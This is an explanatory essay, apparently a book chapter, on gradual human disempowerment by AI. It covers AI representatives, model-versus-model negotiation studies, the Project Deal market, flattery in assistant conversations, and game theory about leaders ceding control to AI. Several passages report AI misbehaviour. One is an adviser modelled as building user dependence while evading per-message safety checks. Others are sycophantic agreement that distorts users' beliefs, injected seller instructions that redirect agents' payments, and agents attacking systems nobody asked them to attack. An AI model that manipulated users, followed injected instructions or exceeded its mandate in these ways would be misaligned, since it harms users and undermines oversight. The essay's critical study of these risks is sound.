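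That model failed its user, so an intent-aligned assistant wouldn't make the same change. Other influences would remain, because people pick up habits from machines without anyone asking for it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for a thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Afterwards, when they described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 3 per cent of participants had noticed the pattern.

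The same thing seems to have happened on a large scale. Yakura and colleagues searched 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by looking at other words that had followed a similar course before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above the estimate. Then people began to mock it as a sign of AI writing, newer models used it less, and it fell to 15 per cent below the estimate. The less notorious "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their estimates. People can evidently come to resist a machine's habits within a couple of years, but mainly the habits they notice.

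Using the word "meticulous" more often is harmless, and changes in word use are weak evidence about whether values spread the same way. A more uniform culture isn't necessarily hostile, but cultural evolution needs variety, because a society that finds its habits harmful needs better ones to adopt. Competition between AI companies may not provide that variety, since models from three rival companies all pushed the students' essays in the same direction.

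Machines have also begun to help choose which ideas succeed. AI wrote or heavily edited 21 per cent of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores a point higher on average. The scores were based less on whether a paper was clear and important, and more on whether others could reproduce its results and put them to use. A scientist who read the AI's draft and agreed with it still made the judgement, unlike one who pasted it in unread. The paper's author can't easily tell which of them submitted the review.

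## A personal AI representative for everyone

An assistant that checks a persuader's claims could also read its owner's tenancy contract, invest her savings, appeal when an office wrongly stops her benefits, and tell her what the town council is about to decide. In the most favourable future, everybody has an AI representative that is capable, truthful and intent-aligned with them. Kulveit and colleagues recommended developing such systems in their 2025 paper, but don't expect them to be enough to prevent disempowerment.

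### Advice in time

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with them in an online discussion of the paper. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to reject any that would lead to humans losing all control. Even a board member who cares only about her own position would want to know whether a reorganisation will make her powerless, and an honest adviser would tell her. Greenblatt finds it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, he thinks everyone else's advisers would notice and the courts could deal with those organisations. Davidson adds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow process gives people time to understand it and to use AI against it.

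Greenblatt made an exception for problems that people can solve only by acting together. The two shipping owners faced such a problem when each handed management to AI on honest advice and both ended up worse off. One of the researchers behind the 2025 paper said that the disagreement depends on whether collective problems get easier as everybody gets smarter, and admitted being unsure of the answer.

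Greenblatt's argument is also stronger for people who already have power. It gives good reason to think shareholders, board members and ministers won't all lose that power by accident. But a cleaner with an equally good adviser may learn exactly how she is losing influence and have no means of stopping it.

Kulveit doubted that even leaders are as free as this argument assumes, because he thinks they mostly serve their institutions in return for status and money. Another reply to Greenblatt imagined an adviser that confirms the danger and says that only a massive reform of government would avert it. The adviser then declines to help, because systems loyal to the government are watching it, and offers mental health tips instead. That adviser also answers to the government, so it isn't the loyal representative Greenblatt has in mind, but it may be closer to what people would get. Kulveit had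 the impression that nobody is seriously trying to align an AI system with a single individual.

### Companies and states get AI too

Kulveit set out his main objection in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (June 2025). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that individual humans have 60 per cent of the agency in today's world, companies 20 per cent and states 20 per cent, where agency is roughly the ability to pursue goals and get results. Individuals' share would grow if only they got AI representatives, but companies and states will have AI too, and they can pay for more of it.

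Suppose AI makes individuals ten times as effective and institutions thirty times as effective (the multipliers are made up). The individuals' 60 becomes 600, and each 20 held by institutions also becomes 600. Everybody can do far more than before, but individuals' share of the total has fallen by almost half, from 60% to a third.

Kulveit offered the percentages only as an illustration. They rest on the assumption, which Greenblatt rejects, that companies and states are agents separate from the people in them. If shareholders direct a company through their own representatives, part of the company's 20 per cent belongs to humans, though mostly to those who own a lot of shares.

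Large companies can already afford better lawyers than their customers can. Kulveit thinks AI would make the contest more unequal, because companies currently rely on human brains, just as their customers do. A woman who sues a large company today may be cleverer than anyone on its side. If her representative is a cheap model and the company runs a much stronger one with a large computing budget, he expects hers to lose. But he calls this unclear and wants both a theory and experiments.

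Kulveit also thinks a company can move its thinking to machines more easily than a person can. A human brain is very good at being one person. A company has to spread its thinking over thousands of people, who misunderstand each other, lose information and wait for replies, so it has more to gain from moving to machines. He would bet that Google is easier to upload than a person. But a representative can serve its owner without being a copy of her. It has to know what she wants, and it can ask when it is unsure.

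Kulveit thinks that limiting companies to the same models that individuals use wouldn't solve the problem, because a company could still run many copies that share all their information and follow one plan. The representatives of a thousand tenants, by contrast, serve people with different goals, some of whom want lower rent while others want the lift repaired or are about to move out. One commenter replied that representatives could still coordinate far better than human negotiators if their owners shared some values.

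Personal AI representatives seem able to help with one large class of problems, those where people agree on what they want but have trouble organizing. If a phone company overcharges a million customers by $20 each and a lawsuit costs $3 million, no single customer will sue. Their representatives could find one another within minutes and collect $3 from each customer. The representatives would have a harder time with questions on which the customers disagree, such as which jobs to reserve for humans.

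### Bargaining with a weaker agent

Several research groups have since run experiments of the kind Kulveit wanted. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate the prices of real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The buyer's model received the retail price and its budget, and the seller's model received the retail price and the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every other model, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

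The researchers then compared pairs in which one side was weaker with pairs of equally strong models. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 per cent more, while weak sellers took in 7 to 14 per cent less for the same goods. Since the sellers' costs were the same, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than their revenue.

The gap between the two roles affects who loses. People deal with companies mostly as buyers, so on these figures a weak representative would cost its owner little per purchase, but more when she sold her house.

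Weak models also broke their instructions more often, through incompetence rather than disloyalty. One small model exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent or less for the stronger models. Overspending was most common when the budget was low. Some models revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

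Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own AI agent. The better models came close to the best possible result when they were given the three businesses that best matched the customer's request. But when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4 per cent with one model and by 65 per cent with another.

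Every model tended to take the first offer it received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. Some businesses put fake instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. These often led several of the weaker models to send all their payments to the business that used them, but hardly affected one of the strongest models.

Today's models are much more capable, so these particular mistakes may be out of date, but the sellers' models have improved too. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the more capable of two models from the same company gets the larger share whether it buys or sells, mainly because it holds out longer. Capability alone didn't determine the winner between models from different companies, so paying for the top model may not guarantee the better deal.

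None of these experiments had human customers, so they can't show whether the losers would notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent with a $100 budget traded for each of them. Nobody could intervene once trading began. The company ran the market four times. In two runs everyone had Opus 4.5, then its best model, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead.

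In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Across the runs, the same item sold for $2.68 more with Opus as the seller and $2.45 less with Opus as the buyer (the average price was about $20). A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, and gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model had produced each one. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be due to chance.

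The finding is awkward for Greenblatt's argument, because people who don't know they have a bad adviser have no reason to look for another. However, a difference of a few dollars on second-hand goods may be trivial, and the participants were volunteers from an AI company. The disadvantage was much larger here than for buyers in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, perhaps because a used bike has no retail price to start from. Fixed prices protect people who bargain badly, but they might become rarer if every shop's AI can haggle with every customer's.

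Unequal representation also has sources other than money. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes inequalities in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. *Agentic Interactions* adds that people differ in "machine fluency", the skill of instructing an agent so that it pursues what they want. In *Project Deal*, however, telling the agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to prices. The interviews in that project lasted less than ten minutes. One agent picked up its owner's taste very well but had too little information about what he owned, and it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

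### What people ask of their assistants

Most people today use an assistant to talk things over, so the best evidence on AI advice comes from those conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Relying on an assistant isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS has lost a skill, but she still gets where she wants to go.

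A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three kinds of disempowerment. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the assistant agreed that secret agents were following her. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

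The researchers also found signs that the harm had happened. Users had adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100, and had acted in ways out of line with their values in about one in 5,600. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant drafted and regretted it at once, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred.

These rates are rough. Human raters agreed with the model to within one level more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. The study looked at single conversations, so it would miss users who later regretted the advice and never told the assistant. It also covered only one company's product.

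The users had usually asked for what they got. They wanted the assistant to say who was right or to write the message for them, and they seldom pushed back. When the assistant distorted reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented things outright. Aligning a representative with its user's intent therefore doesn't settle what it should do when the user's wishes conflict. A man who asks for a furious message to his brother wants it now but may not want it tomorrow, and a loyal assistant has to decide which wish to serve.

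Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had apparently come to believe something false. Their ratings were well below average when they had acted against their values. Users who still believe a falsehood have no reason to resent the adviser for it, as they might for a decision they regret.

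### An adviser paid in approval

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled what happens when an adviser that can only talk is rewarded for approval. He illustrated how reliance grows with a driver who uses an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later he follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone, though his destination never changed.

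The model calls the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice ε. In each round, the adviser either gives its most helpful answer or sends a message designed to build dependence, such as a flattering one. Reliance then changes according to

ε (next round) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly a message builds reliance, which is zero for a plain answer. The factor (1 − ε) means that each reliance-building message adds less as the person relies more on the adviser. People who rely on an adviser question it less and rate it higher, so building dependence lowers approval somewhat at first but raises it in every later round.

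In Oberman's numerical example, a dependence-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval. If the person starts with no reliance, the message raises their reliance, ε, by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval to each later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser gives each round 5 per cent less weight than the one before. In a 15-round session, the later gains from a first-round message total 0.097 after discounting, less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds they total 0.102, so the adviser starts to build dependence. If the relationship never ends, the adviser keeps building dependence for about 64 rounds, until the person follows roughly 47 per cent of its advice, and then goes back to plain answers. If the discount is only 1 per cent per round, it continues until the person follows about 90 per cent.

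No single message from the adviser has to be harmful, so a safety check of individual answers would find nothing wrong. Confirming at launch that users aren't dependent wouldn't help either, because the adviser makes them dependent afterwards. Wiping its memory often enough removes the incentive to do this, but the adviser then forgets its client. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on, but the adviser may still try to reach the cap. Neither measure restores what the person has already lost by following bad advice.

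The adviser in this model isn't loyal. A representative that cared about its owner's wishes would have no reason to build dependence she didn't want, and Oberman credits a helpful adviser for the good it does. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. It leaves out the fading of skills with disuse too, which even a perfectly loyal adviser doesn't prevent. A driver who has followed good directions for ten years is as lost without them as if the adviser had planned the dependence.

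### Would anyone sell the truth?

Greenblatt's argument depends on truthful advisers being widely available, but the companies that supply them will sell what customers reward. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that customers reward flattery. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses in training to predict which answers people prefer, on prompts designed to draw an assistant into making the user's judgments for them. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. Training with such a model may therefore be less biased towards flattery than raw ratings are, but it doesn't discourage flattery either.

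Markets supply honest advice when customers can see the results. If an accountant wrongly tells a client that she owes no tax, she finds out when the bill arrives. Bad advice about a marriage or a political party isn't exposed this way, and *Project Deal* suggests that people may not even notice a bad price. For bargaining, at least, outsiders could catch what customers miss. Anthropic showed how by running the same market four times with different models, which nobody could do with human lawyers. A consumer organisation could publish such comparisons every month. It would be much harder to test whether an adviser tells its owner unwelcome truths about her own life.

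Customers also have to worry about the company behind the adviser, which may earn money from the shops the adviser recommends. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) proposes a law requiring AI developers to give outside companies deep access to their models, so that those companies could compete to align the same model with different users. Developers wouldn't have to publish the models, since that would create security risks. Someone who distrusted a developer's motives could then buy its model from a company that made money only from her subscription. But if customers preferred to be told they were right, that company would still lose them by disagreeing.

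Even an imperfect representative could leave people better off than they are now. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts early evidence that people with weaker agents lose out, but points out that online platforms already have enormous power over their users. An agent that compared every shop and ignored the advertising could take away much of that power. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequalities people live with today.

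### Equal representatives in one assembly

Proposed remedies for unequal AI agents include a basic service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials might work when one person sells furniture to another, but a tenant can't insist on a landlord with an equally weak AI if every landlord in town has a strong one.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay proposed a more radical plan, in which the government would give each citizen an equally powerful AI that they could adjust to their own values. These representatives would debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. The commenter thought personal AI would be a bad arrangement without such a structure, because rich people could buy more and faster systems, and reckless people could gain an edge by supervising theirs less. Another commenter added that even equally intelligent advisers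 would do more for the rich, since many profitable strategies require starting capital.

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), gives a theoretical reason for a structure like this. It models agent design as a game in which everyone builds an agent to serve their own interests and all can end up worse off, as the two shipping owners did. It recommends a mediator that changes the incentives. In an assembly, the owners' representatives could agree that both firms would keep human managers, and the assembly could make the agreement law.

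The plan requires trusting the government, which would own the machines that ran every citizen's representative. The government could quietly weaken its critics' representatives, or train every representative to find its proposals reasonable. Equal representation would also fail if people could run stronger private systems outside the assembly, so the commenter wanted to ban such systems. A single country could enforce the ban at home, but its companies would then compete with foreign companies that had no such limits.

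Kulveit agrees that technology alone won't be enough. He thinks representatives help at the margin, and that people also need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". That approach depends heavily on the state, which may stop needing its citizens. Representatives can't make the state need people, but they could help people use their leverage while it still does. For example, voters could press for a law that guarantees everyone a minimum of computing power for their representative and forbids officials to read or alter the representative.

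## Rival leaders who each have an obedient AI

Ordinary citizens may have too little leverage to win guarantees, but presidents and company chiefs have plenty, so they are the hardest case for the gradual disempowerment argument. Suppose a few of them run the leading states and AI companies, and each has a capable, truthful AI system that does what its principal wants. If even these leaders would lose control, there is little hope for anyone else, but if they would keep it, the process would stop with power concentrated among them.

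In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power. He expects a few countries and companies to dominate AI, with dozens of people controlling them, and asks why those people would compete so hard, or accept such extreme changes in their culture, that they lost control. If alignment is solved, he argues, truthful AI advisers would warn them in time, and such a small group could make a deal, which AI could help them negotiate. Even without a deal, he suggests, they could retreat to a bunker or have copies of their brains stored while their AI systems competed, and later take control of whatever those systems had won.

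The bunker is of little use to the side that loses. But the rest of the question is hard to answer, because the answer has to explain why leaders who see what is coming would let it happen anyway.

### Two teams

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, described how that could happen in an online exchange with Greenblatt. Two teams, A and B, each consist of some humans and their AI. Humans run both teams at first, and each team decides whether to leave them in charge for another week. Only the team that is stronger at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans tell their AI to maximise the team's power. Team B's humans give the same instruction, but add that they must be certain to remain in charge. Krueger predicts that Team A will survive but its humans will no longer be in power.

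A's AI can choose any available plan, while B's can choose only plans that keep people in charge. A therefore does at least as well as B, and does better if the most powerful plan doesn't keep people in charge. Because only one team survives, even a tiny advantage is enough for A to win.

Greenblatt questioned why only one team should survive, and asked instead how much power B would lose relative to A, and whether the loss would happen once or every week. He also thought that B's humans could give their AI a better instruction by telling it to make the humans themselves as powerful as possible. Their AI could then do everything A's AI did, while spending a little to keep them alive and letting them decide how the resources were eventually used. He put the cost of feeding everyone on Earth at about 1 per cent of the world's output. On this view, B would win almost half the time even if the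 winner took everything. Another participant replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would cost far more than feeding them.

Much of the disagreement is about what "in charge" means. If a president has to approve every military decision, her army will lose to one that doesn't wait for approval. But if she only decides what the army is for, and can change her mind, staying in charge puts her army at very little disadvantage. A loyal AI system would preserve her control over the army's purpose, even if she rarely used it.

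Another of Krueger's arguments doesn't depend on slow human decisions. A loyal AI might tell its principal that it can build a successor that will win but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and the principal might agree. If this happened seven times at the same odds, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48 per cent (0.9⁷). This answers Davidson's point about truthful advisers, because the principal knows the risk and takes it. However, the scenario ends with a disloyal AI in control, so the world has stopped being human-aligned by the time people lose power.

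Greenblatt estimated how much caution might reduce a company's chance of winning if nobody had solved alignment yet. In the example, a careful company is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead. It spends one month on safety, which gives it a 50 per cent chance of making its system safe. It stays ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its chance of winning with a safe system is one in six. Without the delay, it would win half the time. Greenblatt thought that a company might have to accept this disadvantage only once, since a trustworthy AI could then help to keep its successors trustworthy. Krueger expected the choice between safety and performance to recur, because good evidence that a system is loyal would take substantial resources to produce each time.

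### Threats and patience

Davidson suggests that the leaders would probably be in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, which can have a stable cooperative solution. Analysts have described the AI race in similar terms, as in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it. Suppose two leaders have agreed to keep humans in charge, and each gets the following payoff per round:

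| | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival hands over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader keeps humans in charge** | 3 | 0 |
| **Leader hands over to AI** | 5 | 1 |

Economists call the payoff of 5 the temptation (T), 3 the reward (R), 1 the punishment (P) and 0 the sucker's payoff (S). If the leaders play only once, both hand over and get 1 each, much as the two shipping owners did.

If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to retaliate permanently, keeping humans in charge until the rival hands over and then handing over in every later round. Let δ be the weight a leader gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every round after that, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good if

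δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With a weight of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14. With a weight of 0.3, breaking it is worth more, 5.4 compared with 4.3. The weight also reflects the chance that the leader will still be around for the next round, so a president who expects to lose office soon has less reason to keep the agreement.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. A leader who expects the other to hand over still does best by handing over too. Truthful advisers could help a lot here by helping both leaders see that the better outcome is available.

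But the threat can fail if breaking the agreement might bring a permanent win. Suppose a leader who breaks it has a chance q of winning permanently and getting 5 in every later round, and the rival otherwise retaliates as before. For the agreement to hold, the weight each leader puts on the future then has to be at least 0.5/(1 − q). If the chance of a permanent win is a quarter, the weight has to be at least two-thirds. If the chance is a half or more, even a very patient leader does better by breaking the agreement.

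Secrecy has a similar effect. If the rival takes *k* rounds to discover that the leader has broken the agreement, the leader gets 5 in each of those rounds, and cooperation holds only if δᵏ is at least 0.5. With monthly rounds and δ = 0.9, the rival has to find out within six months. If the rival never finds out, the leader always does better by breaking the agreement.

A deal may also be impossible if leaders care only about being ahead. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses a qualitative model of national competition over AI to suggest that arms races could follow if countries base their decisions on their rivals' relative AI power. In the game, two leaders who cared only about their share of power would each get half whether both kept the agreement or both broke it. R would then equal P, so the required weight would rise to 1, which no leader who discounts the future at all can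 reach. Leaders who also want to stay in charge of their own countries have more to gain from a deal.

Davidson's confidence is therefore reasonable if no one can win with a single move and the rivals can watch each other closely. Advanced AI could make monitoring easier and cheating less attractive, for example by detecting a secret data centre within a week. But it could also make a single winning move possible by turning a month's lead into a permanent one, which would make cheating more attractive.

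### Copying whatever works

Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is another reason to think careful leaders could keep up. The name comes from games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a sure way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, and only one player can win.

Christiano applied a rough version of this idea to competition for influence over the future. If people with aligned AI start with 60 per cent of the world's resources, they can copy any strategy that works for the others and expect to keep about 60 per cent of the influence. They need to differ from the others only in what they eventually do with that influence. Greenblatt's reply to Krueger is a specific case of this argument. A leader can copy her rival's factories, weapons and investments without copying the decision to give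 up control of them.

One commenter objected that people make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't, so an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without that restriction. Christiano answered that the principal doesn't have to choose the strategy. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, she can tell it to make money and keep her in control of the company and its profits. But he worried that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, even though the assumption says they can keep their share.

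Copying also doesn't work where the majority decides. Davidson points out that if a few people want a good long-term future and own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, they could invest it well and still have 1 per cent later. But if everyone votes on how to use the resources of outer space, the minority may get nothing.

### Does growth beat everything else?

In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a more basic weakness in the assumption. He accepts that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. Parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at fighting, and people could similarly let AI do the competing and still have it serve what they care about. He asks whether good values would then be at a disadvantage because of their content.

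Some races leave everyone worse off, such as an arms race between two countries that would both rather spend the money on something else. Carlsmith is optimistic that people can avoid many of these races by coordinating, since every participant would like to stop. He thinks Alexander's essay on multipolar traps doesn't distinguish them clearly enough from a harder problem, in which one competitor wants the thing that makes the race destructive.

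His example is a competitor with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn everything in one galaxy to reach the next 1 per cent faster. A rival that wanted the galaxy for any other purpose, even for making paperclips, wouldn't do this and could fall behind. The locust would have no reason to accept a truce, because it likes what it is doing. How much this matters depends partly on whether defenders in space have an advantage over attackers, which nobody knows.

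More ordinary differences can also make the assumption fail. A leader who won't lie or terrorise civilians can't copy a strategy that requires it. People who care about fragile human bodies have to protect them from attack by an opponent that doesn't. Someone who stops to consider whether a plan causes suffering may lose to someone who doesn't. Carlsmith also warns against taking comfort in the success of liberal democracies, because a hundred years of history is a small sample of the ways people could organise a society.

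Coordination won't solve this harder problem, so the usual answer is to prevent such competitors from arising or growing too strong. Governments might forbid anyone to create an AI with locust-like values, or limit military power and expansion into space. Carlsmith isn't sure how bad a locust world would be, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and might be conscious. He also finds these controls frightening because they could lead to tyranny or stagnation, but he concludes the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition.

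No head of state is a locust in this sense. When a member of the audience raised a similar point, Carlsmith replied that competition can gradually push in that direction. He means partly that people start to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. For example, a minister may build up an army to protect the country's towns and later close the towns' hospitals to pay for it.

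A leader who loves power for its own sake has a strong reason not to give it up. If competition favours such leaders, the likely result is a world run by a few ruthless people. For every human to lose control, competition has to favour leaders who want their country or company to win even if no human runs it afterwards.

### Davidson argues against himself

Davidson looked for a way leaders could come to think like that. In his best case for the opposing view, no small group could easily make a deal, because there are about 20 leading AI companies, several blocs of countries with their own AI, and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. Hundreds of executives, owners and officials would have to agree, and democratic checks and balances would make this harder.

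Most of these leaders wouldn't expect to die if they failed. They would be wasting humanity's long-term future, but that may not worry someone who is rich and comfortable today. They would also adopt beliefs that justified what they were already doing, such as that AI deserves to replace humanity or that nobody should care what happens in 20 years. They would take warnings as personal attacks and choose AI systems that played down the danger. Some would refuse even a favourable deal with people they considered wicked, as Davidson thinks happens between Israelis and Palestinians.

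Rival leaders might also be unable to check each other's promises. Before one country's AI can trust another's, it has to inspect the other system's training data and code for anything hidden or faked. The second country refuses because nobody has verified the inspecting AI, which might pass on what it learns, so the inspection can't go ahead.

Rivals have made arms agreements before without trusting each other. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile launchers, and under a 1987 treaty each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Understanding a computer program is much harder than counting missiles. But countries might be able to agree on limits that inspectors can see, such as the number of chips in a data centre, even if they never let anyone read the code.

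One of the researchers behind the 2025 paper added that a deal needs a way to divide the gains, and that there is often no clearly correct one. Two countries might both want AI development to slow down. The leading country would want a limit that preserved its lead, while the other would want time to catch up. Each could reject the other's offer even though both would prefer either offer to an unlimited race.

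Most of Davidson's story assumes AI systems that don't seek power but still serve their owners badly, using more than 99 per cent of what they produce for their own ends. He then tried to retell the story with alignment solved. In that version, companies know how to make truthful AI but stop selling it because it makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. The companies don't want to admit this even to themselves, so eventually their own executives have no truthful adviser either.

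Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely. He objected that AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also want honest answers, and a company could keep a truthful model for its own use. His objections are strongest for top leaders, who can commission an honest adviser even if none is on the market, though they might not act on its advice.

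### What leaders did in 2026

In 2026, several people who run leading AI companies publicly warned that they were in a dangerous race. This is an imperfect test of the argument, because they partly feared that AI would disobey them. But it does show that some leaders stay in a race they know is dangerous, even as they warn about it.

The companies might have tried to make a deal among themselves. In June, after Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verifiable pause, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competition law might prevent one. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

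Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly building its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and speed limits, with government help where the law prevented such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

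Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. In the repeated game, embedded evaluators shorten the time it takes to discover a breach of the agreement.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that rival leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both reacted favourably. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement between the major AI companies, but warned that other forces were still pushing for speed.

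The US government was less enthusiastic. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. By late October, Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

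Amodei tried again in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

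Yet the heads of rival companies were asking for limits too. On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. They concluded that the companies "don't trust themselves, or each other" in an unregulated race (quoted in Political Wire, *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations*, 2026).

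David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

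A chief executive caught in a prisoner's dilemma would ask for a rule that binds everybody, but so might one who wanted to keep out new competitors. The details of the rule could show which motive is behind the request, for instance whether it places a heavy burden on small companies that pose little danger. A waiting period that applied equally to all the leading companies would slow Anthropic down but might leave it in the lead. That makes the proposal easier for Amodei to offer, and gives his rivals reason to be suspicious even if he is sincere.

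As Davidson expected, several leaders saw the danger and said so, even though their AI advisers were far weaker than the ones he imagined. But making a deal has so far not been as easy as he expected, even among a few companies in one country whose chiefs broadly agreed. The chiefs asked for an outside enforcer, much as the two shipping owners would have had to, and by early December they didn't have one. That may still change, since a few months is a short time in which to pass a law.

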